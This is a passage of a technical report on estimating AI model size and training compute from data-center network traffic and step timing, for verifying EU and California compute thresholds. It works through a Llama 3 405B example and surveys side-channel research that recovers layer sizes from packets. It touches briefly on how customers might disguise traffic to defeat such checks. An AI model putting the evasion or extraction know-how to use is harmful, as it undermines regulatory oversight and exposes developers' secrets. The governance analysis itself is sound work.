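# Estimating model size and training compute from network traffic and step timing

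## What an outside observer sees, and what a compute threshold asks

Estimating model size and training compute from network traffic and step timing means inferring how large an AI model is, and how much computation has gone into it, from the volume and timing of the data that chips exchange during training. The observer has no access to the developer's code, training data or finished model. Cloud providers are often in this position because they own data centers where developers train models and run the network that connects the chips, but their contracts bar them from inspecting what customers compute. The method is of interest because the European Union and California have tied legal duties for AI developers to the amount of computation that goes into a model, and the authorities have few ways to check the amounts that developers report.

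Suppose a provider has leased 16,384 chips, in 2,048 servers of eight, to a single customer. For sixty days, the links between the servers fill with data every six seconds and then go nearly quiet. The provider cannot read the data, but it can count the bytes, time the bursts and look up the lease. Can it tell from this whether the model has 50 billion parameters or 500 billion, how much text the chips process in each six-second cycle, and whether the total computation has passed a legal threshold?

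### One training step

A language model is a mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameter count (N) is the usual measure of a model's size, and the largest models with published parameters have more than a trillion. Text enters the model as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. To train the model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text through it and adjusts the parameters to gradually improve its prediction of each next token.

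Training adjusts the model's parameters in steps. Each step begins with the forward pass, in which the chips run a batch of tokens through the model and compare its predictions with the actual text. In the backward pass, they work back through the model from the errors and compute a gradient for every parameter, a number showing how a small change to that parameter would raise or lower the error. The chips then combine their gradients, update the parameters and start on the next batch. The batch size (B) is the number of tokens that all the chips together process per step, often several million for a large model. The step period (T) is the time from one step to the next. A sixty-day run with a step period of six seconds has 864,000 steps.

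Nearly all the arithmetic happens in the forward and backward passes. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers.

The chips must combine their gradients because none of them processes the whole batch. The developer sets up many full copies of the model, called replicas, and gives each a different share of the tokens. Each replica therefore computes somewhat different gradients, and their weights would diverge if each replica used only its own. So they average their gradients over the network and all make the same update. This exchange, called gradient synchronization, produces the bursts of traffic that the provider sees.

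Each parameter has one gradient, which training software usually stores in two or four bytes. The volume of each exchange therefore grows with the size of the model and doesn't depend on how many tokens the replicas have just processed. The interval between exchanges does depend on how many tokens each chip processed, and on how fast it processed them. An observer would start from the volume to estimate N and from the interval to estimate B.

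In practice, software commonly starts sending the gradients of the model's last layers while the backward pass is still computing gradients for the earlier ones, which spreads the burst over part of the step. Some widely used schemes also send parameters between replicas along with the gradients, so a model of the same size produces more network traffic.

### Three ways of splitting the work, and which of them reach the network

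In data parallelism, each replica processes its own share of the batch. The replicas sit in different servers, so their synchronization traffic normally crosses the network between servers and passes through the provider's switches.

Data parallelism alone is not enough for a large model. An H100, an Nvidia chip that many developers have used for training, has 80 gigabytes of memory. A 400-billion-parameter model needs 800 gigabytes for its parameters at two bytes each, before counting gradients, so each replica has to be split across many chips. Developers do this in two ways, often at once.

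Pipeline parallelism splits the model into groups of layers held on different chips. The chips with the first layers pass their intermediate results to the chips with the next ones, and in the backward pass the corresponding gradients travel the other way. To keep every group busy, the software cuts each replica's share of the batch into small portions and sends them through one after another. This produces a series of modest transfers between neighboring groups during the step. Their size depends on the number of tokens in a portion and the width of the layers, not on the total number of parameters. Developers usually send these transfers over the networks between servers, which handle them well.

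In tensor parallelism, several chips share the work within a single layer. They have to merge partial results more than once in every layer, and they wait while they do it. Developers therefore usually keep this traffic inside one server, on direct links between chips that are many times faster than the outside network, so it never reaches the network switches. Nvidia now sells systems that extend the same kind of fast link to 72 chips in a rack, and someone observing the network can't see traffic that stays within such a rack.

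The 16,384 chips might form 128 replicas of the model, each spread over 128 chips. Within a replica, sixteen servers hold successive groups of layers, and the eight chips in each server split every layer it holds. Each chip then holds about one 128th of the model and synchronizes its gradients only with the chips that hold the same part in other replicas. A provider that mistook the burst from one chip for that of the whole model would underestimate the model's size by a factor of about 128. The provider needs to know the layout to scale the measurement up. The addresses on the traffic help somewhat, because chips that hold the same part exchange data with one another and not with the rest.

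Mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the parameters, add another stream of traffic. During each step, tokens travel to whichever chips hold the parameters they need. If those chips are in other servers, this traffic shares the links with gradient synchronization, and an observer has to separate the two before using the byte count to estimate N.

### Who can measure what

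An estimate requires the bytes per step, the step period, the number and type of chips, and the length of the job. The observer's vantage point determines how many of these are available and how reliable they are.

A cloud provider or data-center operator knows from the lease which chips were rented and for how long. It also has whatever its switches log. The useful entries are flow records, which give the endpoints, start time, size and duration of a transfer but not its content. Ordinary flow records can be too coarse to time training steps. Connections between training chips often stay open for the whole job, and a switch that writes one record a minute combines ten six-second steps in each record. To measure the step time, the provider would have to read the byte counters on its switch ports about once a second.

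Measuring network traffic has an advantage over measuring activity on the chips when customers rent "bare-metal" servers, on which they run all the software. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of what cloud companies could do for AI regulators, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note that chip activity is difficult to measure on such servers, but that the provider still controls its network.

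A verifier appointed by a regulator or under a treaty may not want to rely on the provider's logs, and could attach its own equipment to the links. A splitter on an optical fiber sends a copy of the light to a device that records the size and arrival time of every packet, which gives much finer detail than a flow record. This also removes the need to trust the operator, which matters most when a developer owns its data center. Heim and colleagues warn that in such cases developer and provider are essentially the same entity and may have an incentive to collude. Each splitter covers only one fiber, so the verifier has to reach enough links to reconstruct the layout, and it still needs a chip inventory it can trust.

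A person outside the building sees none of the internal traffic, and the data center's internet connection reveals little because a training run exchanges little data with the outside world. An outside observer can still measure electricity and heat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that power meters can reveal a large cluster and support a rough conversion into FLOP, and that infrared imaging can reveal an undeclared site. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, whereas 16,384 H100s at full load draw about 11 megawatts for the chips alone. A site that large would be hard to overlook. But power use alone does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based detector would raise a false alarm. Outside observation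 can therefore show that a large computer is running somewhere, but it cannot supply the byte counts needed to start estimating N.

Customers can encrypt the traffic between servers, but the provider and the verifier can still observe its volume and timing. Encryption scrambles a packet's contents but leaves its length nearly unchanged and its departure time the same. A 20-gigabyte burst every six seconds stays about the same size and keeps the same interval. Encryption can hide the header fields that identify the type of operation a packet belongs to. If each link is encrypted separately, someone reading from a splitter on the fiber also can't see the packet's endpoints, but they are still visible at the switch, which has to decrypt a packet to forward it. To disguise volume or timing, a customer has to do something else, such as sending dummy data, which uses network capacity, or delaying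 real data, which takes time.

### What providers already collect

Heim and colleagues listed the kinds of data that compute providers hold and how a regulator could use each kind. They drew on public material, the privacy policies of large and small providers, and conversations with companies, including six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024. They distinguish several uses. Identity verification establishes who the customer is. Workload classification identifies the type of job, such as training a model or serving a finished one to users. Compute accounting estimates the number of operations, and detailed workload verification checks details such as the training data or the model's architecture.

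| Kind of data | Examples | Possible uses | Do providers collect it? | Can customers distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer information | Name, billing address, IP addresses, times of access | Identity verification | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing-related technical data | Hardware configuration, hours of use | Workload classification, compute accounting | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
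| Cluster-level data | Power consumption, bandwidth use between servers | Workload classification, compute accounting | Yes | In part, probably with a loss of performance |
| Server-level data | Activity of chip cores, use of memory bandwidth | Workload classification, compute accounting | Some do | In part, probably with a loss of performance |
| Workload-level data | Code, training data, hyperparameters (settings such as batch size) | All of the above except identity, and detailed workload verification | No | Unclear |

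A traffic-based estimate uses billing data on chips and hours, which a customer can hardly falsify, and cluster-level data on bytes and seconds, which is less reliable because a customer could alter it with some effort.

The "yes" for cluster-level data also needs qualifying. In a more detailed appendix, Heim and colleagues report that only some providers already collect bandwidth figures between servers, though existing tools would allow it. Bandwidth figures are also less detailed than flow records. A company can monitor congestion by measuring how full its links are, without logging which chip sent how much data to which other chip and when. The inventory is better evidence that providers could keep such logs than that they keep them now, or at the resolution an estimate requires.

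Providers do not collect batch size (last row) or the model's architecture, which fixes N. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers can probably establish a job's type and total computation from information already available to them, but that checking the architecture is largely impossible without seeing the customer's code or data. They describe bandwidth use between servers as related to the quantity of computation on each server, but give no equation. A method that derived N and B from traffic would therefore let providers work out two values that only the customer now knows. Regulators might welcome that, but customers who regard the size of an unreleased model as a trade secret would have reason to object.

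### What the thresholds ask

A compute threshold is a legal or treaty limit, measured in training FLOP, above which duties or prohibitions apply. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has high-impact capabilities, and its developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and mitigate systemic risks (Erben, Negele and colleagues, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2025, a study for the Commission's research service). California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and later fine-tuning counts toward the total (*California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2025, a summary by the law firm Orrick). Both laws remain in place. The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 (Help Net Security,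 *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), and the July 2026 amendments left the Act's core requirements unchanged (National Law Review, *EU AI Act Readiness*). In the United States, attempts to override state AI laws had produced an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement by late November 2026, but no statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

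The compute figures that determine whether a model crosses these thresholds come mainly from its developer. In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. According to Erben and colleagues, this can fail if a developer reports too low a number or doesn't report the model at all. The AI Office can demand documents, and sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists their subjects as safety and security, copyright, and summaries of training data, but not training compute. In California, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped them to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Ansari concludes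 that neither the EU, the United States nor the United Kingdom has an independent technical means of verifying reported compute. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 came closest to giving US cloud providers a federal role by directing them to report foreign customers who trained very large models, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

An independent check could be useful without being very precise. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator compare two estimates of the same run, one based on the hardware and one on the parameters. Estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two, but the researchers would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. They also propose asking cloud providers for data on the job, but note that about 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe, where EU law is harder to enforce.

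Both thresholds apply to the total compute for each model, regardless of its parameter count or batch size, and the lease alone helps bound that total. The peak speed of an H100 is about 10^15 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the 16,384 chips in the example are H100s and ran at peak for all sixty days, they performed about 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold. (With 8-bit arithmetic the peak doubles, and the lease no longer rules out crossing that threshold.) Real training falls well short of the peak. The share of the peak that goes into the model's own training computation is the utilization (U). Heim and colleagues assume 34 percent when they estimate that 10^26 operations take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days. Their hardware estimate is high, since at the 16-bit peak those inputs give about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. At 34 percent utilization, the chips in the example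 would perform 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly three times the EU threshold.

That total covers everything the customer trained, however, while the legal threshold applies to a single model. Three models trained one after another in the same sixty days, with equal compute, would each end up just under 10^25. The lease would look the same whether the customer trained one model or three. Traffic might distinguish the two cases, since models of different sizes would produce bursts of different volumes. If all three were the same size, the provider would see only two interruptions in an otherwise steady rhythm, and hardware failures also interrupt a single large training run.

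## The calculation from bytes and seconds to parameters and FLOP

The provider can estimate the parameter count from the bytes that the chips send in each step, and the number of steps from the step period. Neither measurement gives the batch size, so the provider can't calculate training compute from traffic alone. Engineers usually use the speed of the chips instead, but then the compute estimate no longer depends on the traffic.

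### From bytes to parameters

The number of bytes needed to average the gradients depends on the method. In the simplest one, every chip sends all its gradients to every other chip that holds the same part of the model, so with 128 replicas each chip would send 127 copies. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that follows training data from text to network traffic, describes how software avoids this by arranging the chips in a ring.

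For example, four chips, one from each of four replicas, might hold the same part of the model and average their gradients in an exchange called a ring all-reduce. Each chip has 4 gigabytes of gradients and cuts them into four chunks of 1 gigabyte. In the first phase, called reduce-scatter, each chip sends a chunk to the next chip in the ring, which adds its own values and passes the sum on. After three rounds, each chip holds the finished sum for one chunk. In the second phase, called all-gather, the finished chunks travel around the ring for three more rounds until every chip has all four. In total, each chip sends six chunks, or 6 gigabytes, to average 4 gigabytes of gradients.

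With d replicas there are d chunks, and each phase takes d − 1 rounds. If the gradients on one chip occupy M bytes, then:

bytes sent per chip per step = 2 × (d − 1)/d × M

The factor in front of M is 1.5 for four replicas, 1.75 for eight and 1.98 for 128. In a large run it is so close to 2 that the exact number of replicas hardly affects it. (It still matters for scaling up from one chip to the whole model.)

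The ring is the most common arrangement, according to *T3* (2024), a paper on overlapping communication with computation, but software can also arrange the chips in a tree. A tree moves the same total number of bytes, but the chips in the middle send more than those at the ends. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) restates a theorem by Patarasuk and Yuan that in any all-reduce at least one chip must send 2 × (d − 1)/d × M bytes, which is what each chip sends in a ring. Applying the ring formula to the busiest chip's traffic therefore gives the provider an upper limit on the number of gradients, as long as the chips do the adding themselves and the provider knows how many bytes each gradient takes up.

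Many large runs perform the two phases of the all-reduce separately. In ordinary data parallelism, every replica stores the optimizer's working data, such as running averages of past gradients, for all the parameters it holds. Developers can save memory by giving each replica only a slice of this data. *MegaScale* (2024), an account of training on more than 10,000 chips, explains that the all-reduce then splits into a reduce-scatter and an all-gather. Each chip receives finished gradients only for its own slice, updates the parameters in that slice and sends the new values to the others.

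In each phase, a chip has to send at least (d − 1)/d times the data in question, as *Efficient Direct-Connect Topologies for Collective Communications* (2022) shows. The total is the same as before if gradients and parameters take up the same number of bytes, but they often don't. A developer may send gradients at four bytes each, to keep rounding errors from building up in the sums, and parameters at two. If g is the number of bytes per gradient and w the number of bytes per parameter sent back, adding up the chips in one replica gives:

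bytes sent per replica per step = (d − 1)/d × (g + w) × N

The provider solves this for N:

N = bytes sent per replica per step × d/(d − 1) ÷ (g + w)

The sum g + w is 4 when gradients and parameters each take two bytes, 6 when gradients take four and parameters take two, and 8 when each takes four. The provider has to assume one of these sums, and if the assumed sum is wrong, the estimate of N is off by the same factor.

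Measurements on small clusters agree fairly well with the formula. In *Network Traffic Characteristics of Machine Learning Frameworks Under the Microscope*, Zerwas, Aykurt and colleagues (2021) trained four image-recognition models of 14 to 171 megabytes, mostly on four servers with one chip each. They recorded packets in more than 75 setups and fitted a regression to the traffic per step. Each additional megabyte of model added 5.7 megabytes of traffic across the cluster, 5 percent less than the 6 megabytes given by the ring formula (1.5 for each of four chips). Model size explained nearly all the variation between runs.

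An experiment on a language model comes closer to the provider's problem, because the researchers split each replica over several chips. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Communication Characteristics of Distributed Training*, trained a model of nominally 3 billion parameters on 32 chips, in four replicas of eight. Their software logged one synchronization per step on the first chip, with 741 megabytes of two-byte gradients. If the replicas synchronized in a ring, that chip would send about 1.1 gigabytes per step. At two bytes per gradient, 741 megabytes corresponds to 370 million parameters, so eight such chips would hold 2.96 billion.

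The model was actually smaller than its name suggests, so that estimate is less accurate than it looks. Li and colleagues' formula for models of this type gives about 2.7 billion parameters for 54 layers with a width of 2,000, including the vocabulary table. The first chip held more than an average share of the parameters because it stored that table as well as the first group of layers. Scaling up from this one chip therefore overestimates the model's size by about a tenth. A provider can avoid the error by adding up the traffic of all the chips in a replica.

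By default, the experiment's training software placed the four chips that synchronized with one another in the same server and sent only pipeline traffic between servers, so a network observer would have seen no synchronization. Li and colleagues had to change the placement to move synchronization onto the network. With 128 replicas and eight-chip servers, synchronization can't stay inside a server, because the chips that hold the same part of the model don't all fit. It could stay inside a rack-sized system if there were only a few replicas.

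In a real run, the burst the provider sees consists of many separate operations. Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, traced one training step of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and counted 202 exchanges per chip, because the software synchronizes the model piece by piece. The provider has to add up the bytes from all the exchanges over a full step period, counting only one direction because each chip receives about as much as it sends.

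### From seconds to steps, and from tokens to FLOP

The number of steps is the duration of training divided by the step period. Counting the bursts directly is safer, because long runs stop often and a provider that divided the length of the lease by the period would count restart time as training. Even a count of bursts includes some repeated work, because after a failure the chips go back to the last saved copy of the model and redo the steps since then.

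To calculate compute from the number of steps, the provider needs the number of operations in each step. For a dense model, in which every token uses every parameter, engineers estimate this as six operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes two, because the chip multiplies each parameter by an incoming value and adds the product to a running sum. The backward pass takes about four, because the chip calculates both how the error changes with the parameter (the gradient) and how it changes with the incoming value, and each calculation takes a multiplication and an addition. The chips need the second result to continue backwards to the preceding layer. Updating the parameters adds little compute by comparison, since it happens only once for the millions of tokens in a batch.

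Training compute (C) is therefore:

C = 6 × N × B × steps

*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI training, gives the same ratio between the two passes and calls the resulting formula a heuristic. The chips may perform more operations than the formula includes, because some developers save memory by discarding the intermediate results of the forward pass and computing them again during the backward pass. This adds two operations per parameter per token, so Li and colleagues use a factor of eight. The extra operations take up chip time, but estimates of training compute normally keep the factor of six because these operations only repeat calculations already counted.

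The formula also leaves out part of the attention mechanism, which compares each token with earlier ones. These comparisons involve no parameters, and their number grows with the length of the text that the model reads at once. Epoch AI's operation counts for attention layers imply that, for the largest Llama 3 model reading 8,192 tokens at a time, the comparisons add at most 8 percent to the formula's count, or about half that if the software skips comparisons with later tokens. At 131,072 tokens, they add at most 134 percent. The factor of six is therefore reliable for ordinary training on short texts but much less so for training a model to handle very long ones.

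### The missing batch size

The provider has now calculated N from the bytes and used the period to find the number of steps. The remaining unknown is B, which does not affect the volume of synchronization.

Avesani and colleagues show why with a small 128-million-parameter model. They want to process 524,288 tokens before each update, but a single chip can hold only 32,768 tokens at a time. One chip working alone has to process 16 portions and add up their gradients. Eight chips process two portions each and then synchronize once, exchanging 256 megabytes of gradients. If they processed four portions each, the batch would double, but the exchange would still be 256 megabytes.

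Zerwas and colleagues observed this in their packet recordings. They trained one of their models with 64, 128 and 512 images per chip in each step. With more images, the bursts stayed the same size and the quiet intervals between them grew longer.

The step period therefore contains some information about B, but it also depends on how fast the chips work. Suppose a provider sees two jobs on the same number of identical chips, with the same bytes per step and the same period of six seconds. The first job processes 16 million tokens per step, and the second processes 8 million with software that is half as efficient. The provider sees no difference in the synchronization traffic, although the first job uses twice as much training compute per step.

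The usual remedy is to describe the speed of the chips with an equation. In one step the chips perform 6 × N × B operations, and they take T seconds to do so. Their combined rate must equal the peak rate of all the chips multiplied by the utilization:

6 × N × B / T = chips × peak rate × U

Several things keep U below 100 percent. Li and colleagues divide a step into computation, three kinds of communication, and idle time while chips wait for work from the preceding group of layers. With four groups of layers and eight portions per step, idle time takes up about 27 percent of the step, excluding synchronization. Their formulas predicted the measured times to within about 10 percent in most experiments, but the researchers had first measured the chips' computing efficiency and the links' speed on their own machines. A provider watching someone else's job has to assume a value for U.

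Once it has done so, it can solve the equation for the batch size:

B = chips × peak rate × U × T / (6 × N)

It now seems to have everything it needs for the total. But when it puts this B into C = 6 × N × B × steps, the factor 6 × N appears once on top and once underneath, and cancels. The step period cancels too, because the number of steps is the duration divided by T. What remains is:

C = chips × peak rate × U × duration

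This is the second of the two methods in Epoch AI's guide, which uses only the hardware and the training time. The provider could have calculated total compute from the lease without looking at the network, and the estimate of N doesn't affect the total's accuracy. If the provider assumes 4 bytes per parameter when the true figure is 6, its estimate of the model size will be 1.5 times too large and its estimate of the batch size 1.5 times too small, but the total will be the same.

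The uncertainty in the total therefore comes from U and from whatever the provider doesn't know about the chips and the hours, though traffic can help with the hours by showing when the chips were training. Epoch AI recommends assuming a U of 30 percent for large language models, but the published values it cites for training on many chips range from 25 percent for GPT-3 to as much as 62 percent for GSPMD, a system Google used to train its language model LaMDA. For the traffic to contribute to the total, the provider would need to learn B or U in some other way, for example from the pipeline transfers, which do grow with the number of tokens.

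### Llama 3 405B, from Meta's side

Llama 3 405B is a good test case because Meta published its configuration in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The model is dense and has 405 billion parameters. For the main stage of training, the paper lists 16,384 H100s in the same layout as the example in the previous section.

Meta did not publish a step period or the number of bytes exchanged, but both can be calculated from the figures it did publish. Values marked "calculated" in the table were calculated for this report from Meta's figures.

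| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 405 billion | Published |
| Chips | 16,384 H100s | Published |
| Replicas | 128, of 128 chips each | Published |
| Batch size (B) | 128 replicas × 16 sequences × 8,192 tokens = 16.8 million tokens | Published |
| Rate achieved per chip | 400 trillion FLOP per second | Published |
| Compute budget | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Published |
| Bytes per gradient | 4 | Published |
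| Bytes per parameter sent back | 2 | Inferred from the use of 16-bit arithmetic |
| Step period (T) | 6.2 seconds | Calculated |
| Bytes sent per chip per step | 19 gigabytes | Calculated |
| Steps | 930,000 | Calculated, assuming a constant batch size |

One step takes 6 × 405 billion × 16.8 million operations, or 4.1 × 10^19 FLOP. The 16,384 chips together perform 6.6 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so a step lasts 6.2 seconds. If Meta's figure for the rate also includes attention, the step is up to 8 percent longer. Meta trained on texts of this length without recomputing intermediate results, so the chips actually performed roughly six operations per parameter per token.

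Each chip holds 3.16 billion parameters on average. Meta divides the optimizer's working data among the replicas as described above. Each chip sends 12.6 gigabytes in the reduce-scatter, at four bytes per gradient, and 6.3 gigabytes in the all-gather, at two bytes per parameter. Meta keeps the gathered parameters in memory until the backward pass has finished, which avoids sending them a second time. The total is 18.8 gigabytes per chip, or 2.4 terabytes for a replica. Sending that much over a chip's 400-gigabit-per-second network link takes at least 0.38 seconds, so synchronization fills the link for about 6 percent of the step.

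Dividing the compute budget by the operations in one step gives 930,000 steps, which at 6.2 seconds each would take 67 days without interruptions. Recovering 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from these numbers doesn't confirm Meta's total, because the number of steps came from that total.

### The same run from the provider's side

Suppose a provider had leased Meta the 16,384 H100s and could see only the network traffic. It would see bursts every 6.2 seconds for 67 days.

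The provider first has to identify from its flow records which chips synchronize with one another. Meta's software opened 16 connections between each pair of chips to spread the load over the network, so the provider has to group each pair's connections before adding up their traffic. If the software uses a ring, the provider can follow the transfers from one chip to the next and return to the start after 128 chips. That gives 128 replicas, and dividing the 16,384 chips by 128 gives 128 chips per replica. The provider leaves out transfers between neighboring groups of layers, which go to other chips.

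It then adds up the synchronization traffic of one replica and finds 2.41 terabytes per step. Multiplying by 128/127 and dividing by 6 bytes gives 405 billion parameters. Adding up the whole replica's traffic is again better than multiplying one chip's traffic by 128, because Meta gave the first and last groups of layers one layer fewer than the others.

The provider can check whether the result is plausible. *MLSYSIM* (2026) describes a simulator that searches for efficient ways to split a model over a given cluster. For a 405-billion-parameter model and 16,384 H100s, it arrived at the same layout of 128 replicas, each with sixteen groups of layers and eight chips per layer. If the provider's estimate of N doesn't fit the layout it observed, it has reason to doubt one or the other. But the simulator was given the true parameter count, so its result can't replace the measurement.

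To estimate the batch size and the total, the provider has to assume a utilization. The next table shows the estimates it would get from the same traffic under four assumptions, with the peak rate rounded to 10^15 FLOP per second.

| Assumed utilization | Parameters | Batch size | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent (Epoch AI's suggestion) | 405 billion | 12.6 million tokens | 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
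| 34 percent (as in Heim and colleagues) | 405 billion | 14.3 million tokens | 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 40 percent (close to the true value) | 405 billion | 16.8 million tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 50 percent | 405 billion | 21.0 million tokens | 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

The parameter count is the same in every row because it is calculated from the bytes. The batch size and total compute rise in proportion to the assumed utilization, and the provider can't tell from the synchronization traffic which row is right. The choice of row doesn't affect which legal thresholds this run crosses, since all four totals are above the EU threshold and below California's.

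Batch size is hard to separate from efficiency. Meta also published settings for training the model on 8,192 chips in 64 replicas, with the same batch size and a rate of 430 trillion FLOP per second per chip. In that configuration, each chip sends 18.7 gigabytes per step, almost exactly as much as before, and the period is 11.6 seconds. A provider would correctly conclude that the model was the same size. It would also notice that a step took 7 percent less chip time (chips multiplied by seconds). This was because the chips ran more efficiently, but a batch 7 percent smaller would have looked the same to the provider.

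The batch size in the real run also changed, unlike in the example. Meta started with a batch of about 4 million tokens, doubled it after 252 million tokens and doubled it again after 2.87 trillion. If the number of chips stayed the same, a provider would have seen bursts of the same size arrive about half as often after the second change. It could reasonably guess that the batch had doubled, since thousands of chips rarely become half as fast from one step to the next. With these changes, the run comes to about 1.1 million steps instead of 930,000, which is consistent with the 1.2 million in Meta's planned training schedule. A provider that counted all 1.1 million bursts but assumed the final batch size throughout would estimate 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 percent too high.

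Another error is to treat 54 days as the length of the run. Meta reports 466 interruptions over that period, but it selected the period to study reliability. Sixteen thousand chips running without a break at 400 trillion FLOP per second each would have performed only 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 54 days, about a fifth less than the budget. Meta put its effective training time at more than 90 percent, so the 67 days of computing in the example would correspond to a lease of up to 75 days.

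## The view that network records reveal the model

The worked example in the previous section assumed that the provider could already find one customer's job on its network, tell gradient synchronization from other traffic, and see where each step began and ended. Researchers have now done all of this without help from the people training the models, and their results are the best argument that network records reveal the model. Some recorded packets and used them to work out the sizes of individual layers in small models. Others, at Huawei Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, reconstructed the layout and timing of very large jobs on their companies' own networks.

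### Layer sizes from packets

Dai, Guo and Wang (2024), in *DNN Architecture Attacks via Network and Power Side Channels*, reconstructed much of a model's design from its network traffic and the processor's power draw during training. These are side channels, or indirect traces of a computation. A DNN is a deep neural network, a category that includes language models.

Dai and colleagues used three Dell desktops with ordinary Intel processors, connected at 1 gigabit per second, which is 400 times slower than the link of a single chip in Meta's Llama cluster. Two machines trained the model. The third was a parameter server, which took the place of the ring in a large cluster by collecting the gradients, updating the parameters and sending them back. The researchers tested 20 small models, most of them for recognizing images, with the training software MXNet.

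MXNet sends gradients one layer at a time, starting with the last. While it sends one layer's gradients, the processor is still calculating those of the layer before, which leaves a break between the two transmissions. Packet sizes reveal these breaks better than timing alone, because a single step can contain about 15,000 gaps shorter than 20 milliseconds. During each break, the training machine sends at least two packets that carry no data, and larger layers produce longer runs of them. Each layer has two blocks of parameters, its weights and a much smaller set of constants called biases, separated by a shorter run of empty packets or a brief request for updated values. An observer can add up the data between two of these separators to get the size of a block in bytes, then divide by four to get the number of parameters (or by eight, if the software stores each one in eight bytes).

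The observer has to record traffic from the start, because MXNet may group several layers together after the first two steps. Each step also has one much longer gap in traffic, between the end of one synchronization and the start of the next, when the machines run the forward pass. The researchers used this gap to find the forward pass in their power readings, from which they worked out the type of each layer. An observer who only wants the parameter count could skip the power readings.

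The accuracy of the recovered sizes depended heavily on how large they were:

| Size of the block | Average error |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 bytes | 70 percent |
| 500 bytes to 50 megabytes | 1.5 percent |
| 50 to 101 megabytes | 6 in 10 million |
| 101 to 151 megabytes | 3 in 10 million |

The 70 percent error comes from only a few stray bytes. In one case, the method measured a 64-byte block as 105 bytes, an excess of about ten parameters. The error for most blocks was about 1.5 percent. Dai and colleagues give errors by layer, not for whole models, but small blocks hold so few of a model's parameters that the total would probably be off by no more than a percent or two.

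One of the researchers' reconstructions supports this view. The test network had ten layers, eight of them 4,096 units wide and the last two 2,000 and 1,000 units wide. The researchers found all ten layers and got the first eight widths exactly right. They estimated the last two as 1,984 and 1,024, which fits their suggestion to round uncertain sizes to multiples of 64. Together, the two errors change the parameter count by about 0.03 percent.

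It is less clear how well the method would work on a large language model. Dai and colleagues did not test it on AI chips, and it handles only models whose layers form a single chain. It can't recover the connections that skip over layers in language models, but this matters little for counting parameters because those connections don't change how many parameters the layers hold. The method's reliance on empty packets to separate layers is a bigger problem. These packets come from the way MXNet sends data over TCP, the internet's ordinary transport protocol, and large training clusters commonly use other software and protocols. An observer of such a cluster might be unable to separate the layers and would then have only the total number of bytes to work with.

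The researchers also ran a busy database on one of the training machines to see whether it would mask the signal. They could still locate the forward pass to within four milliseconds, in passes lasting about three to seven seconds. But with the database running, they tested only the steps that use power readings, not the recovery of sizes from packets.

### Step timing can mislead

Dai and colleagues also measured the step period of seven models. Here are their figures:

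| Model | Training images | Step period |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10 | 0.08 seconds |
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 8.6 seconds |
| VGG13 | CIFAR-10 | 10.6 seconds |
| Ten-layer test network | CIFAR-10 | 11.4 seconds |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 14.6 seconds |
| ZFNet | Caltech-101 | 27.9 seconds |
| AlexNet | Caltech-101 | 31.6 seconds |

Within the VGG family, the periods of the three models rise with their size. Across families, a longer period does not always mean a larger model. AlexNet is smaller than VGG16, but its period is more than twice as long. The researchers attribute this to the dataset, since the pictures in Caltech-101 have far more pixels than those in CIFAR-10 and each one therefore takes more computation.

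This is another form of the batch-size problem from the previous section. The view that network records reveal the model is therefore much better supported for byte counts than for timing.

### Encrypted traffic

Unlike the desktop experiment, a second attack involved encryption. In *FLARE*, Shuvo, Hossain and colleagues (2025) studied federated learning, in which devices such as phones train copies of a shared model on their own data and send only their updates to a central server. Their eavesdropper sat at a Wi-Fi access point and recorded the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets from a small Nvidia computer, a Windows laptop and a MacBook.

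Shuvo and colleagues point out that each update takes up about four bytes per parameter, so dividing its size by four would give an estimate of the model's size. They instead used a classifier to sort models into two families, convolutional networks (mostly for images) and recurrent networks (for sequences such as sensor readings). The classifier scored 98 to 99 percent on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms when its training data included all the types of model in the test, and 88 to 91 percent when the test included new types. It was worse at distinguishing models within a family.

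A comparison of the classifier's inputs is more useful to a provider. One version used only summary statistics over windows of four to five minutes, such as average packet size and packets per second, while another used details of individual packets. The summary version did better in every test, and with new types of model it did about as well as the two combined. This suggests that fairly coarse records can be informative, but it doesn't show that they reveal size. Sorting models into families would also be of little use for learning about large language models, which nearly all belong to the same family.

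### The layout of very large jobs

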